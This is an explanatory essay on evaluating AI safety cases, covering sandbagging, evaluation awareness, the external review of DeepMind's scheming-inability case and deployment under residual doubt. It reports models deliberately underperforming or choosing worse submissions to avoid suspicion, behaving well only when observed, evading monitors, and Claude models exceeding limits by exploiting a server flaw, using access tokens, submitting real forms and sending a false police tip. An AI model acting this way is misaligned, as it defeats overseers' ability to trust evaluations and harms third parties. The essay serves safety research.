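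Detecting sandbagging from answers alone is difficult. Neuropsychologists use multiple-choice tests to catch patients who exaggerate their problems. A patient who does not know the answers should score at chance, so one who scores well below chance must know which answers to avoid. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this idea to small language models told to underperform. The models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so a below-chance check would be a poor way to catch them.

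There is less evidence of frontier models sandbagging without being told to. Anthropic saw no sign that Opus 4.6 had done so in a way that would affect the company's safety decisions, although the model's scores on two tests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons fell slightly during training for unexplained reasons. Anthropic found one transcript in which Mythos Preview had several submissions with unfairly good scores and chose a worse one to look less suspicious.

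Anthropic still thought it unlikely that sandbagging had undermined its tests of Mythos Preview's ability to act covertly. One reason was that scores on some of these tests had risen plausibly across model generations, and a sandbagging model would have had to match that trend. This argument is reasonable, but Anthropic was surprised that Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.6 on two other tests. Anthropic remained moderately confident in the results, though less so than for previous models.

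### More realistic tests

An imperfect remedy can still raise the ceiling. Suppose a further check would expose half of the dangerous models that the shared flaw hides, and it finds nothing. The chance that a dangerous model passes all the tests and the new check falls from 10% to 5%, so the ceiling rises from 10 to 20. The developer could not gain as much from a thousand more of the original tests.

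One such check is to make tests resemble real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, kept everything up to a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. On all three of their measures, awareness in these simulations was within a factor of 2.6 of its level in real conversations. For types of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half after a release, the simulations correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time.

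Simulations largely avoid the usual signs of a test, but they can still have other flaws in common. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The true figure was 35.2. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so a larger simulation in the same environment would have repeated it.

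Simulations can also miss rare harms. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. Developers therefore need invented scenarios for extreme situations, where realism is harder to achieve. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness depends on how plausible the task is, not how realistic the scenario is, so adding convincing details to an implausible task may not help.

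### Evidence from real use

Anthropic relies heavily on monitored use inside the company before release, which it describes as "inherently immune" to evaluation awareness. This is true in the sense that a model cannot correctly recognise real work as a test. But a model might behave well at work because it expects someone to notice if it misbehaves.

Anthropic acknowledges in its report on Opus 4.6 that a misaligned model could decide it cannot risk getting caught and do nothing noticeable for months, even after public release. In that case, a clean record would not be good evidence of alignment. Anthropic considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because it would expect earlier, clumsier failures to have given a warning. That argument weakens as models improve, and Anthropic gave it less weight for Mythos Preview because the increase in capability was larger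 than in previous releases.

Evidence from real use therefore avoids the narrow problem that a model may recognise tests, but not the broader problem that it may behave well only when observed. Real use is also less varied and less hostile than deliberate testing, so it provides little evidence about situations that have not yet come up.

### Interpretability

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, so it does not depend on what the model's outputs reveal. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran most of its important evaluations both with and without steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested. If a model behaves well in both conditions, its good behaviour is less likely to depend on recognising the test.

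It is hard to know whether the steering worked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model that produces a marker when it treats a situation as an evaluation. Telling the model it was not being evaluated almost eliminated the marker, while steering its internal activity was less effective. A clean result under steering could therefore mean that there was no problem to find or that the model still recognised the test. A bad result is also ambiguous, because Feng and colleagues found that steering can weaken refusals directly.

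Anthropic acknowledges that it has no direct evidence that steering would reliably reveal misbehaviour that depends on recognising a test, and that it did not use steering in its most realistic audits of Mythos Preview. Steering probably raises v, but nobody can say by how much without trying it on models known to be hiding something.

### Models deliberately trained to misbehave

Such models, which researchers call model organisms, can serve as positive controls. They can show how often a dangerous model would pass the usual audit, though they do not remove the shared flaw. In Anthropic's exercises, an automated auditor found the problem in 7 of 10 models instructed to behave oddly, and rated all four models whose training had made them subtly misaligned as worse than their normal counterparts. In another exercise, a person working with an automated auditor identified all three saboteurs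 without flagging either of the two harmless models. But in the most recent exercise that Anthropic described in April 2026, its audit missed a model that misbehaved only under conditions the audit did not include, although its separate monitoring detected the harmful behaviour.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a harder exercise, in which one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging. The first team could also give the models harmless oddities, such as switching languages, to mislead detectors.

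These exercises are still too few to support a high value of v. Even if an audit caught ten out of ten model organisms, its true miss rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence limit, which would make v only 0.74 and the ceiling about 4. Supporting a v of 0.99 would take about 300 independent model organisms with no misses. They would also have to resemble the dangerous models that might arise by accident, and nobody knows what those would look like. Kaur points out that if the real model reacts to tests differently from the model organism, the measured detection rate will be too high. This is a serious concern because Anthropic's exercises mostly used models much weaker than Mythos Preview.

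### How independent the sources are

In April, Anthropic described its sources of evidence as "often independent". The two main parts of its assessment covered whether Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful and whether monitoring and security would stop it. Both parts used tests of the model's ability to act covertly. If the model had sandbagged on those tests, Anthropic would have had too much confidence in both parts, so it would be wrong to multiply the two risks as though they were independent.

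Anthropic's two main answers to evaluation awareness, real use and steering, differ enough that they probably would not fail for the same reason, but they mostly cover different situations. Real use provides the evidence about ordinary work, while Anthropic relies on audits with steering for extreme or adversarial scenarios. In extreme scenarios, Anthropic therefore has only steering to answer the doubt, and steering is the less proven of the two.

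Claude models also did much of the grading and monitoring. To check for errors or collusion, Anthropic's researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, a substantial minority of which they chose by methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few cases where the models had missed something important. This check is useful because human readers are unlikely to miss the same things as a model, although they could still miss subtle misbehaviour.

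A developer could make such dependence visible by listing, for each source, what would make it give a reassuring result for a dangerous model. The developer should then group sources that have the same answer and multiply only ratios from different groups. In the earlier example, ten tests that share a flaw have a combined ratio of 10. An eleventh test with that flaw would add nothing, but a result with a ratio of 6.8 and an unrelated flaw would raise the total to 68. It is difficult to show that flaws are unrelated, since a model that can hide its abilities in tests may also be better at hiding them at work.

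## Whether narrow evidence can defeat a broad safety claim

Ten clean results can provide little more evidence than one if the tests share a flaw. A single bad result can outweigh thousands of good ones, depending on what the developer has claimed.

One confirmed attack on an outside computer refutes the claim that a model never attacks one, just as a single success at a task refutes the argument that a model can't do it. The attack may still be compatible with the claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 runs end in an attack.

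Many safety claims are less clear than either of these. "The model respects access restrictions" could mean that it always does or that it nearly always does. A developer can rely on the first meaning when it decides to deploy and retreat to the second when someone reports an exception. Reviewers should settle which meaning is intended before they weigh any incident.

A counterexample also has to meet every condition in the claim. To refute "severe harm requires stealth", a critic needs a case in which the harm was severe and nobody needed stealth to cause it.

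### Why specific information usually wins

Most birds fly, so someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird should expect Tweety to fly. If they then learn that Tweety is a penguin, they should stop expecting it, even though most birds still fly. This is the principle of specificity in defeasible reasoning, where new information can overturn a conclusion. The specific fact takes precedence because it includes the general one. Every penguin is a bird, so reasoning from "bird" alone would discard relevant information without adding any.

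An overall rate is an average of the rates for different kinds of task. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 20% of the tasks it cannot finish otherwise, and never in other tasks. If 0.5% of ordinary tasks are of the first kind, the overall rate is 0.005 × 0.2, or 0.1%. A customer whose work contains 10% of such tasks will see a rate of 2%. Both figures are correct, but the customer should use the 2% figure.

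Specific information can still lose when there is too little of it. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, and a class with two members has no reliable statistics. A simple way to combine the two sources is

estimated rate = (k × general rate + failures) ÷ (k + runs),

where the failures and runs are those of the specific kind, and k is the number of such runs that the general record is worth. Suppose a model fails 1 in 1,000 tasks overall and then fails one of its first two tasks of a new kind. If the new tasks closely resemble the old ones, k might be 1,000, and the estimate is 0.2%. If they are very different, k might be 10, and the estimate is 8.4%. The disagreement between someone alarmed by an incident and someone unmoved by it is often a disagreement about k.

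The extra detail also has to be relevant. Any failure is unique if described in enough detail, so a developer could otherwise dismiss every incident as a special case. Finally, preferring the more specific evidence does not help when neither class contains the other. If most Quakers are pacifists and most Republicans are not, these facts alone do not determine what to expect of a Quaker Republican. Comparisons between AI systems and human employees often have this problem.

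### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case that drew a broad conclusion from narrow tests. The case, presented in Phuong and colleagues' *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, is about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The case's top-level claim is that the model, when used inside the company, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned".

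The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Stealth here is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and how people are using and watching it, and its ability to use that knowledge and look for more. If the first premise is true, Google DeepMind only has to rule out one of the two abilities. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model has each ability. The chance that it has both is 4% if the abilities are independent, but could be as high as 20% if the same flaw in the tests hid both.

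The first premise depends on a comparison with employees. Google DeepMind argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill to commit sabotage. The second premise depends on 16 tests, which Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) describe in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

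Five of the tests concern stealth. In the first, the model has to find an opportunity for subversion, carry it out and remove the traces. In the second, it has to phrase prohibited content so that a monitor misses it. The third tests rule-breaking over a long strategic task. The last two test whether the model can work around a pattern of oversight and whether it can push a person towards a bad decision unnoticed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the first two, which the reviewers consider the most informative. The last two provide weak evidence of stealth ability. In the final test, models swayed people 35–56% of the time without detection.

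The other 11 tests concern situational awareness, and the model failed most of them. Nine test whether the model realises that it cannot finish a task without changing a configuration file. The remaining two involve repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. The reviewers therefore count the 11 as about three distinct tests.

### What the external review found

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. Google DeepMind clarified the top-level claim before the reviewers started and had a chance to comment on a draft, but otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents. They used Assurance 2.0, which one of them, Bloomfield, helped create. Each reviewer first read the case alone to avoid groupthink. They then worked together to identify how the model could cause harm, list defeaters and weigh the test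 results, aiming to show that the system was unsafe.

Their most useful finding concerns the gap between what the tests measured and what the case claimed:

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the stealth that real scheming needs. | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than people on the stealth tasks. | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks top human-level stealth. | Weak |
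| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the situational-awareness tasks. | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tasks lacks basic situational awareness. | Weak |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks sufficient situational awareness. | Weak |

The reviewers gave no likelihood ratios, because they thought the inputs would be too subjective, but invented figures can illustrate how one result supports a narrow claim more strongly than a broad one. Suppose a model that lacks stealth fails the tasks with probability 0.9, and a model that can be stealthy on tasks like these fails them with probability 0.15. The likelihood ratio for the narrow claim is then 6. A model that can be stealthy in real use, but only with tools or a memory that the tests left out, would often fail the tasks too. If including such models raises the probability of failure to 0.6 for models with real-world stealth, the ratio for the broad claim is only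 1.5. Someone who started at even odds on each claim would be 86% confident in the narrow claim and 60% confident in the broad one.

The tools and memory are a serious omission from the tests. The reviewers modelled the deployed system as 11 components, including memory, monitors and human reviewers, and found that the tests covered only the language model. Software that links many harmless-looking steps could make up for some of the model's lack of stealth, and a prompt full of internal documents could make up for some of its lack of awareness.

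This also threatens the first premise. If a model with stealth but no awareness could cause severe harm when someone put the relevant facts in its prompt, ruling out awareness would no longer be enough. The reviewers recommend that Google DeepMind show the model lacks both abilities. That would make the case more robust, but it would not rule out harm that requires neither ability.

The review lists 20 defeaters, half of which Google DeepMind had already identified. This is to the company's credit, and the reviewers call the case unusually explicit. But Google DeepMind did not explain why the remaining risks were acceptable. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or meant it as exploratory research. They judged it by the standard for deployment, which is harsh if the case was meant as research.

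### Whether accidents can refute a claim about covert acts

The first premise assumes that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers offer two main counterexamples. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

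Google DeepMind had not said how much harm was severe, so the reviewers set thresholds of $1 billion in losses, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss fell below the financial threshold, but the case shows how little time an overseer may have. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, and at that rate it would have reached $1 billion in under 100 minutes. A saboteur who does not mind being caught afterwards only needs to stay hidden until the damage is done.

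The CrowdStrike outage passes the threshold and refutes Google DeepMind's claim about people as worded, because the claim is not limited to intentional harm. Google DeepMind's best reply is that it meant people trying to cause harm. The outage is weak evidence about them, since nobody at CrowdStrike was under suspicion or had anything to hide. On this reading, human accidents and AI sabotage are overlapping classes, like Quakers and Republicans, and evidence about one does not simply override a claim about the other.

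The reply only partly succeeds. If a harmful change can get through by mistake, someone could submit a similar one on purpose. Even if checks catch 99% of harmful changes, a saboteur who can keep trying is likely to get one through eventually. A human employee who made dozens of suspicious mistakes would probably lose their job before that happened, but an AI system might stay in use because people expect it to make mistakes and may not connect errors by different copies of it.

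The reviewers mention a better counterexample only in passing. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost about €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions that one trader, Jérôme Kerviel, had hidden with fictitious trades. This was deliberate, covert and well above the threshold. Google DeepMind could answer that anyone who hides positions that large has top human-level stealth. Unless that level is defined, nobody can tell whether this answer is fair or just makes the premise impossible to refute.

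Google DeepMind has two further defences. First, in other work it describes severe harms as those "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and a costly computer outage may not qualify. But a developer that leaves a threshold undefined cannot fairly set it after seeing the counterexamples. Second, the paper's text repeatedly limits the argument to severe harm through scheming, which would make accidents irrelevant. But the reviewers understood that the company had worded the top-level claim broadly on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, accidents that got past oversight are relevant.

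The CrowdStrike and Société Générale examples therefore remove much of the support for the first premise. They do not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro could cause severe harm, but the burden of proof is on the developer, so losing that support is enough to damage the safety case.

### Counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. A counter-case can combine several doubts that would look minor if listed separately, and the developer can dispute its claims and evidence.

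The first counter-case contains six arguments about the evaluations, and the reviewers consider any one of them sufficient if it is strong enough. One argument is that the situational-awareness tests are nearly all alike, and another is that only two of the five stealth tests provide meaningful support. Both are specific to this case, and Google DeepMind could respond to them with better tests. A third, discussed earlier, is that testing alone cannot establish failure rates of around one in a billion. This applies to every frontier model, so it is a reason to want other kinds of evidence but not to trust this case less than others.

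The second counter-case, about human oversight, is stronger. The safety case does not specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene or who can shut the model down. It also does not define "internal deployment", which could mean deployment within one research laboratory or across a company with about 185,000 employees. Without these details, an outsider cannot check whether oversight is sufficient.

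The third counter-case is that tests of a product are not enough without evidence about the organisation behind it. For example, results for one version of a model may not hold after an update, so someone has to control which version is in use. Such controls are standard in aviation and nuclear power, and Google DeepMind may well have them, but the published case doesn't include them.

### The defeaters still open in August 2026

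In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested whether a customer could use Google DeepMind's safety case. They imagined a company, RobotCorp, that makes robots for shared workspaces and wants a Gemini 2.5 agent to write its code. RobotCorp started its safety case from Google DeepMind's argument and added its own controls.

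The resulting list has 18 defeaters, and the new controls had fully superseded only one of them. Eleven concern the inherited argument about what the model cannot do. These include objections that both halves of the argument rely on the same kind of test, that tools and memory might make the model stealthier, and that the model might recognise the tests. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues say that many of the 18 would defeat a safety case based only on inability but matter less in RobotCorp's case, which relies mainly on controls. They recommend deleting the inherited argument.

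They also argue that Google DeepMind's case relied only partly on the model's inability to cause harm. It also assumes that the company's own staff and systems are watching the model, and a customer who buys the model does not get that monitoring. RobotCorp also has a lower harm threshold of $10 million, a hundredth of the figure in the April review. A model that cannot cause a billion-dollar loss could still cause one above $10 million, so the original claim would not be enough for RobotCorp even if it were true.

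### How far a few incidents should move a general claim

Real incidents involve the models themselves, so they avoid some of the problems with analogies to human accidents. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on outside websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that the company listed four types of behaviour and said the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

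Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that when a university's analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in the server and used it to run its own commands and finish the calculation. The article also reports that Mythos 5 used access tokens from a local government's property map to get data that normally costs money, and that an unreleased model submitted a real government form after losing its practice copy. Anthropic describes most of this as persistence, meaning that Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

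In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide while practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was inventing example content, not trying to deceive anyone.

These incidents affect different general claims by very different amounts:

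| General claim | Effect of the October incidents |
|---|---|
| Claude never takes unauthorised actions on outside websites. | Refuted |
| Claude stops when a restriction blocks its task. | Much weaker, because several models failed to stop in unrelated settings |
| Anthropic quickly notices unauthorised actions. | Much weaker, because the police tip went unnoticed for 72 days |
| Such actions are rare. | Little change without a count of the opportunities |
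| Claude has no hidden dangerous goals. | Little change, because a merely persistent model would do the same things |

The small amount of harm is limited evidence that Claude is safe, because the police department's spam filter, which Anthropic did not control, kept the tip from reaching investigators.

Anthropic's July disclosure of cyberattacks by its models shows how much a rate depends on what people count. According to Fortune (2026), the figure of 141,006 given earlier is the number of test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, not those in which it went online. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding of three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

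Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If Anthropic had claimed a rate below 1 in 10,000, this would support the claim, because a model at that limit would have produced about 14 such runs. But perhaps only runs with a working internet connection are relevant. For illustration, if there were 600 of those, the rate would be 1%. In September, Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found four cases, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. That is about 1 in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no comparable opportunity.

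The narrower class is more informative here because the cause is known. All four cases happened in tests built by one outside partner, whose setup told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access when it was online. Anthropic adds that the models were running without the classifiers and monitoring that normally accompany released models. A customer who uses Claude with those safeguards, on work Claude knows is real, should therefore not expect a rate of 1%, but a company that runs similar tests should worry about that rate even if the overall rate is tiny.

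Researchers can also use an incident to decide what to measure. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation and tested two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, but still at "concerning rates". They took these actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world. That caution is reasonable, but the finding is not very reassuring, because in the original incidents, models had been told that a real environment was a simulation. The evidence fits the claim that these models behave well when they believe their actions are real, but does not support the broader claim that they behave well whenever their actions are real.

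The July incidents also bear on Google DeepMind's first premise. The April reviewers had described a scenario in which someone gives a test environment too much internet access and an agent causes harm outside it, without needing stealth or situational awareness. Something similar then happened at Anthropic, where the earliest incident dated from April and the review that found it began on 23 July. The harm was far from severe, and the models were not Google's. Still, an AI system acting under a developer's ordinary oversight matches the premise more closely than a faulty update at CrowdStrike does.

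### Narrowing the claim

The usual way to fix a claim that goes beyond its evidence is to narrow it. The April reviewers recommend that Google DeepMind either limit its top-level claim to severe harm through scheming in a particular internal deployment, or add arguments covering the other ways severe harm could happen. The narrower claim would be easier to defend, and CrowdStrike would no longer be a direct counterexample.

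But deploying the model exposes people to every kind of harm, not just harm through scheming. If the safety claim covers only some of those harms, something else has to cover the rest. Google DeepMind's safety framework also deals with misuse and models that automate AI research, but the reviewers note that it leaves out honest mistakes and combinations such as a person misusing a scheming model.

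Narrowing a safety claim makes the argument sounder but doesn't reduce the risk from the uses it excludes, which can easily be most of the total. Suppose 98% of a model's use falls within the narrowed claim and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm per year, while the other 2% has a 1 in 100 chance. Weighting each chance by its share of use gives a total of about 1 in 4,800, and 95% of that comes from the excluded 2%.

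Narrowing a safety claim works better when the developer also prevents the situations the claim excludes. RobotCorp's claim covers one combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions for three months. If any of these changes, the agent can propose code but cannot merge it until the company has repeated its checks. Anthropic did something similar in October when it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. A claim that Claude will not attack outside websites during those tests can now rely on the missing connection instead of Claude's judgement. The restriction does not apply when customers give Claude internet access.

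A developer may also narrow its claim after each incident until the claim fits every known fact and predicts nothing. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tell reviewers to ask whether a case becomes coherent only by narrowing the boundary of the system. Reviewers can also check whether the developer can justify the new boundary without mentioning the incident. "Claude is safe when it knows its actions are real" passes this check because it identifies a cause that researchers can test, whereas "Claude is safe except in that partner's tests" fails it.

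RobotCorp's team first narrowed its proposal from general use of Gemini to a coding agent for product developers. It then dropped Google DeepMind's assumption that oversight works as well on AI as on people, and instead set a measurable target for how many deliberately planted harmful changes the checks catch. This removed four of ten doubts about oversight, because the new argument no longer depended on human reviewers outsmarting the agent. A related doubt remained, because the automated checks might all miss the same harmful changes.

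The case was still too weak for deployment because RobotCorp had not yet gathered evidence that its new controls work, so the team changed the decision the case was meant to support. Managers would now decide only whether to pay for more work on the controls, and they could reverse that decision later. The case therefore only had to show that a convincing argument for deployment might be possible.

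## Whether a system can be deployed while doubts remain

RobotCorp's managers could postpone deployment until they had better evidence, but a developer with a finished model usually has to decide whether to deploy it while some doubts remain that no practical test will remove. The developer can withhold the model, document the doubt and accept the risk, assume the model is dangerous and add safeguards, restrict who may use it, or deploy it and withdraw it if monitoring reveals problems. The best choice depends on how likely the doubt is to be correct and how bad each kind of mistake would be.

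### How much confidence a decision needs

Suppose a developer is 95% confident that its model lacks a dangerous skill, and that withholding the model would forgo $50 million in benefits. If the model does have the skill, releasing it without safeguards will cause a loss L. Deploying is better than withholding when

(1 − confidence) × L < $50 million.

If L is $100 million, the expected loss is $5 million, and confidence above 50% is enough. If L is $10 billion, the expected loss is $500 million, and the developer would need to be more than 99.5% confident. The same evidence therefore justifies deployment only in the first case.

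Barrett and colleagues point out that standards for aircraft software and car electronics specify how much rigour each level of risk requires. Frontier AI has no such standard, so developers have to decide for themselves.

The table compares the five responses when the possible loss is $10 billion. The 22% is the confidence that a developer would take a dangerous system out of service within a week, which Bloomfield and Rushby calculate from Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical figures. All the other figures are invented.

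| Response | What the developer still has to show | Assumed effect | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | Nothing | Forgoes all the benefits | $50 million |
| Accept the doubt | The risk is small enough to ignore | None | $500 million |
| Assume the skill is present and add safeguards | The safeguards work | Prevents 95% of the harm and costs $10 million | $35 million |
| Restrict use to vetted customers | The customers are trustworthy and nobody else gets access | Prevents 98% of the harm and forgoes $30 million in benefits | $40 million |
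| Deploy, monitor and withdraw if necessary | Withdrawal would come before the harm | Prevents 22% of the harm and costs $5 million | $395 million |

Safeguards are the best option here, but withholding the model would be better if they prevented less than 92% of the harm. Relying on safeguards replaces doubt about the model with doubt about the safeguards. This is often an improvement, because testers can attack safeguards directly, whereas a test for a dangerous skill may miss it if the model underperforms.

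The responses also place the burden of proof differently. The developer has to show that a system is safe, so withholding it is the default. Deploying with monitoring alone comes close to reversing the burden, because the system stays in use until someone finds a problem.

The calculation includes everyone's losses, but a developer may count only its own. If it expected to pay just $500 million of a $10 billion loss, its expected cost from deploying without safeguards would be $25 million, and it would go ahead. This is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the required level of confidence.

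### Which doubts a developer can accept

Assurance 2.0 allows a finished case to contain residual doubts, and Barrett and colleagues summarise its three kinds:

- **Deductiveness doubts** are about whether the sub-claims really guarantee the claim above them. In the hacking example, there might be a cyber risk that is neither a conventional nor a novel attack.
- **Evidential doubts** are about the quality of the evidence. They include small weaknesses that affect many results, such as a grader that occasionally misses a successful break-in.
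- **Interior doubts** are about whether a logically valid step applies in this setting. A model without network access cannot attack outside computers, but one of its tools might give it access.

The probability that the claim is false is at most the sum of the probabilities of the three kinds of flaw, as in the sum-of-doubts method.

Barrett and colleagues tentatively propose a fourth kind, contextual doubt, for outside factors that the developer cannot control. For example, criminals might acquire a new tool that makes the model more useful to them. The new category overlaps with the old ones, since Bloomfield and Rushby already give the example of a system that is built to survive one sensor failure but might face more. It is still a useful reminder that contextual doubts can become more serious after release even if nobody changes the system.

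Bloomfield and Rushby also sort residual doubts by severity. A significant doubt poses a risk above the threshold for concern, so the developer must eliminate or mitigate it. A minor doubt poses a risk below the threshold, and a group of minor doubts is manageable if their combined risk also stays below it. For example, if the threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm and each minor doubt adds 1 in 200,000, ten of them add up to 1 in 20,000, which is acceptable, but a hundred add up to 1 in 2,000, which exceeds the threshold. Negligible doubts are too trivial to matter even in large numbers.

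To accept a doubt, the developer must consider how likely it is to have misjudged the doubt and how bad the consequences could be if it has. This test is demanding for a frontier model. If the worst consequence is a $10 billion loss and the threshold is an expected loss of $1 million, the chance of a misjudgement leading to that loss must be below 1 in 10,000. Barrett and colleagues note that Assurance 2.0 does not appear to provide a method for this assessment. In practice, a developer can probably accept only doubts that could not plausibly lead to the worst outcomes.

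Whoever approves a system despite a doubt should understand that doubt. In their study of RobotCorp, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues propose that decision-makers keep a register of what they do not understand and whether it matters. This would make it harder for an executive to approve a long safety case and later blame the engineers for a problem listed in it.

### Monitoring for attacks that nobody has seen

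The published hacking template relies on monitoring to detect novel cyberattacks after release, because nobody can test a model's ability to carry out an attack that nobody has thought of. But the monitoring might be too slow. If the developer accepts this as a residual doubt, it has to estimate how likely an undetected attack is and how much damage it would do. Barrett and colleagues point out that the developer cannot make these estimates convincingly for an unknown kind of attack, which was the reason for relying on monitoring.

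Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that novel attacks carried out without AI have gone undetected for many weeks. This history is a rough starting point, since it doesn't give the probability of the next attack, but it makes the template's claim of detection within one day look doubtful.

One proposal is to rely more on resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it. A hospital that can restore its systems from offline backups in two days has some protection against any kind of attack. A developer could then estimate the harm without predicting the attack. But backups do not undo deaths or the theft of patients' records, and the developer usually cannot control whether hospitals keep backups.

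Withdrawal has similar limits. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues consider several challenges for RobotCorp, including the delay between detection and response, growth in the agent's capabilities while the safety claim is still in force, and code already in shipped products. Switching off the coding agent would not remove its code from a robot in a customer's factory.

Monitoring works better when use expands gradually. A new type of aircraft enters service in small numbers, so the initial evidence only has to cover the first months of flying. Each safe period is then evidence for expanding the fleet, as long as someone reports and investigates every incident. An AI developer could likewise start with a few customers and expand only if nothing goes wrong. A developer that releases a model to millions of people on the first day loses most of this advantage.

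The safety case also needs updating as circumstances change. According to thezvi, Anthropic's 2026 policy requires it to explain how a new model changes the previous risk report. The explanation is due when Anthropic releases the model or, for a model used only inside the company, within 30 days of realising that the model requires one. The company could therefore use an internal model for some weeks before revising the argument for its safety.

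### Which doubts to investigate first

Developers rarely have time to investigate every doubt before deciding whether to deploy a system. The priority score described earlier is only the last of three steps in Barrett and colleagues' method.

The developer first investigates doubts about whether the argument's logic is valid, because better evidence cannot fix an invalid reasoning step. The developer then investigates doubts that, if correct, would force the largest changes to the system or the argument, because those changes could make other work obsolete. The remaining doubts are ranked by score.

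In the shutdown example, neither doubt affected the logic and both needed changes of similar extent, so their order depended on the scores. If attacks go undetected for too long, the developer could reduce the model's ability to carry out novel attacks. If managers might refuse to shut the system down, the developer could have an independent authority oversee that decision.

Barrett and colleagues also advise developers to use scarce experts or computing power while they are available. They acknowledge that the score treats doubts as independent, although one evaluation might resolve two doubts, or a change made to address one might also remove another.

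The score has no separate term for severity of harm. Suppose one doubt has a 70% chance of being correct and could lead to a $1 million loss, while another has a 5% chance and could lead to a $10 billion loss. If refuting them would take equal effort and raise confidence equally, the first gets the higher score, although the second has about 700 times the expected loss. Developers should also ask whether resolving a doubt could change their decision. If they would add the same safeguards either way, they can investigate it later.

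### Adding safeguards without proof of danger

The best-known decision of this kind came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had not determined whether Opus 4 crossed this threshold. But the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

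According to Anthropic, its policy at the time required the stronger protections both for models that reached a threshold and for models that the company had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below it. A failed inability argument was therefore enough to trigger safeguards, even without evidence that the model was dangerous. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic called this a "bias towards caution" in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

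The protections included classifiers that blocked certain harmful exchanges, analysis of conversations after they took place, rewards for people who reported ways around the classifiers, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. Anthropic focused on universal jailbreaks, techniques that reliably get past a system's safeguards, because it thought making a weapon would require long and repeated help. It expected to strengthen the classifiers against a newly discovered technique within days or weeks, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

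This was a sensible response, but Anthropic still needed inability arguments to conclude that Opus 4 did not require the next level of protection, ASL-4. It also had to make sure the safeguards were running, and the gap on its contractor platforms began that same month.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company treated the system as having "High" biological and chemical capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI was cautious partly because tests show only a lower bound on what a system can do. It also warned that tests can overstate capability, since a system that finds the answers online can score well without having the skill being tested.

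The resulting safeguards included refusing potentially dangerous requests and having experts review flagged ones. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI staff member who said that, despite the uncertainty, releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI later took the same precaution with gpt-5-thinking.

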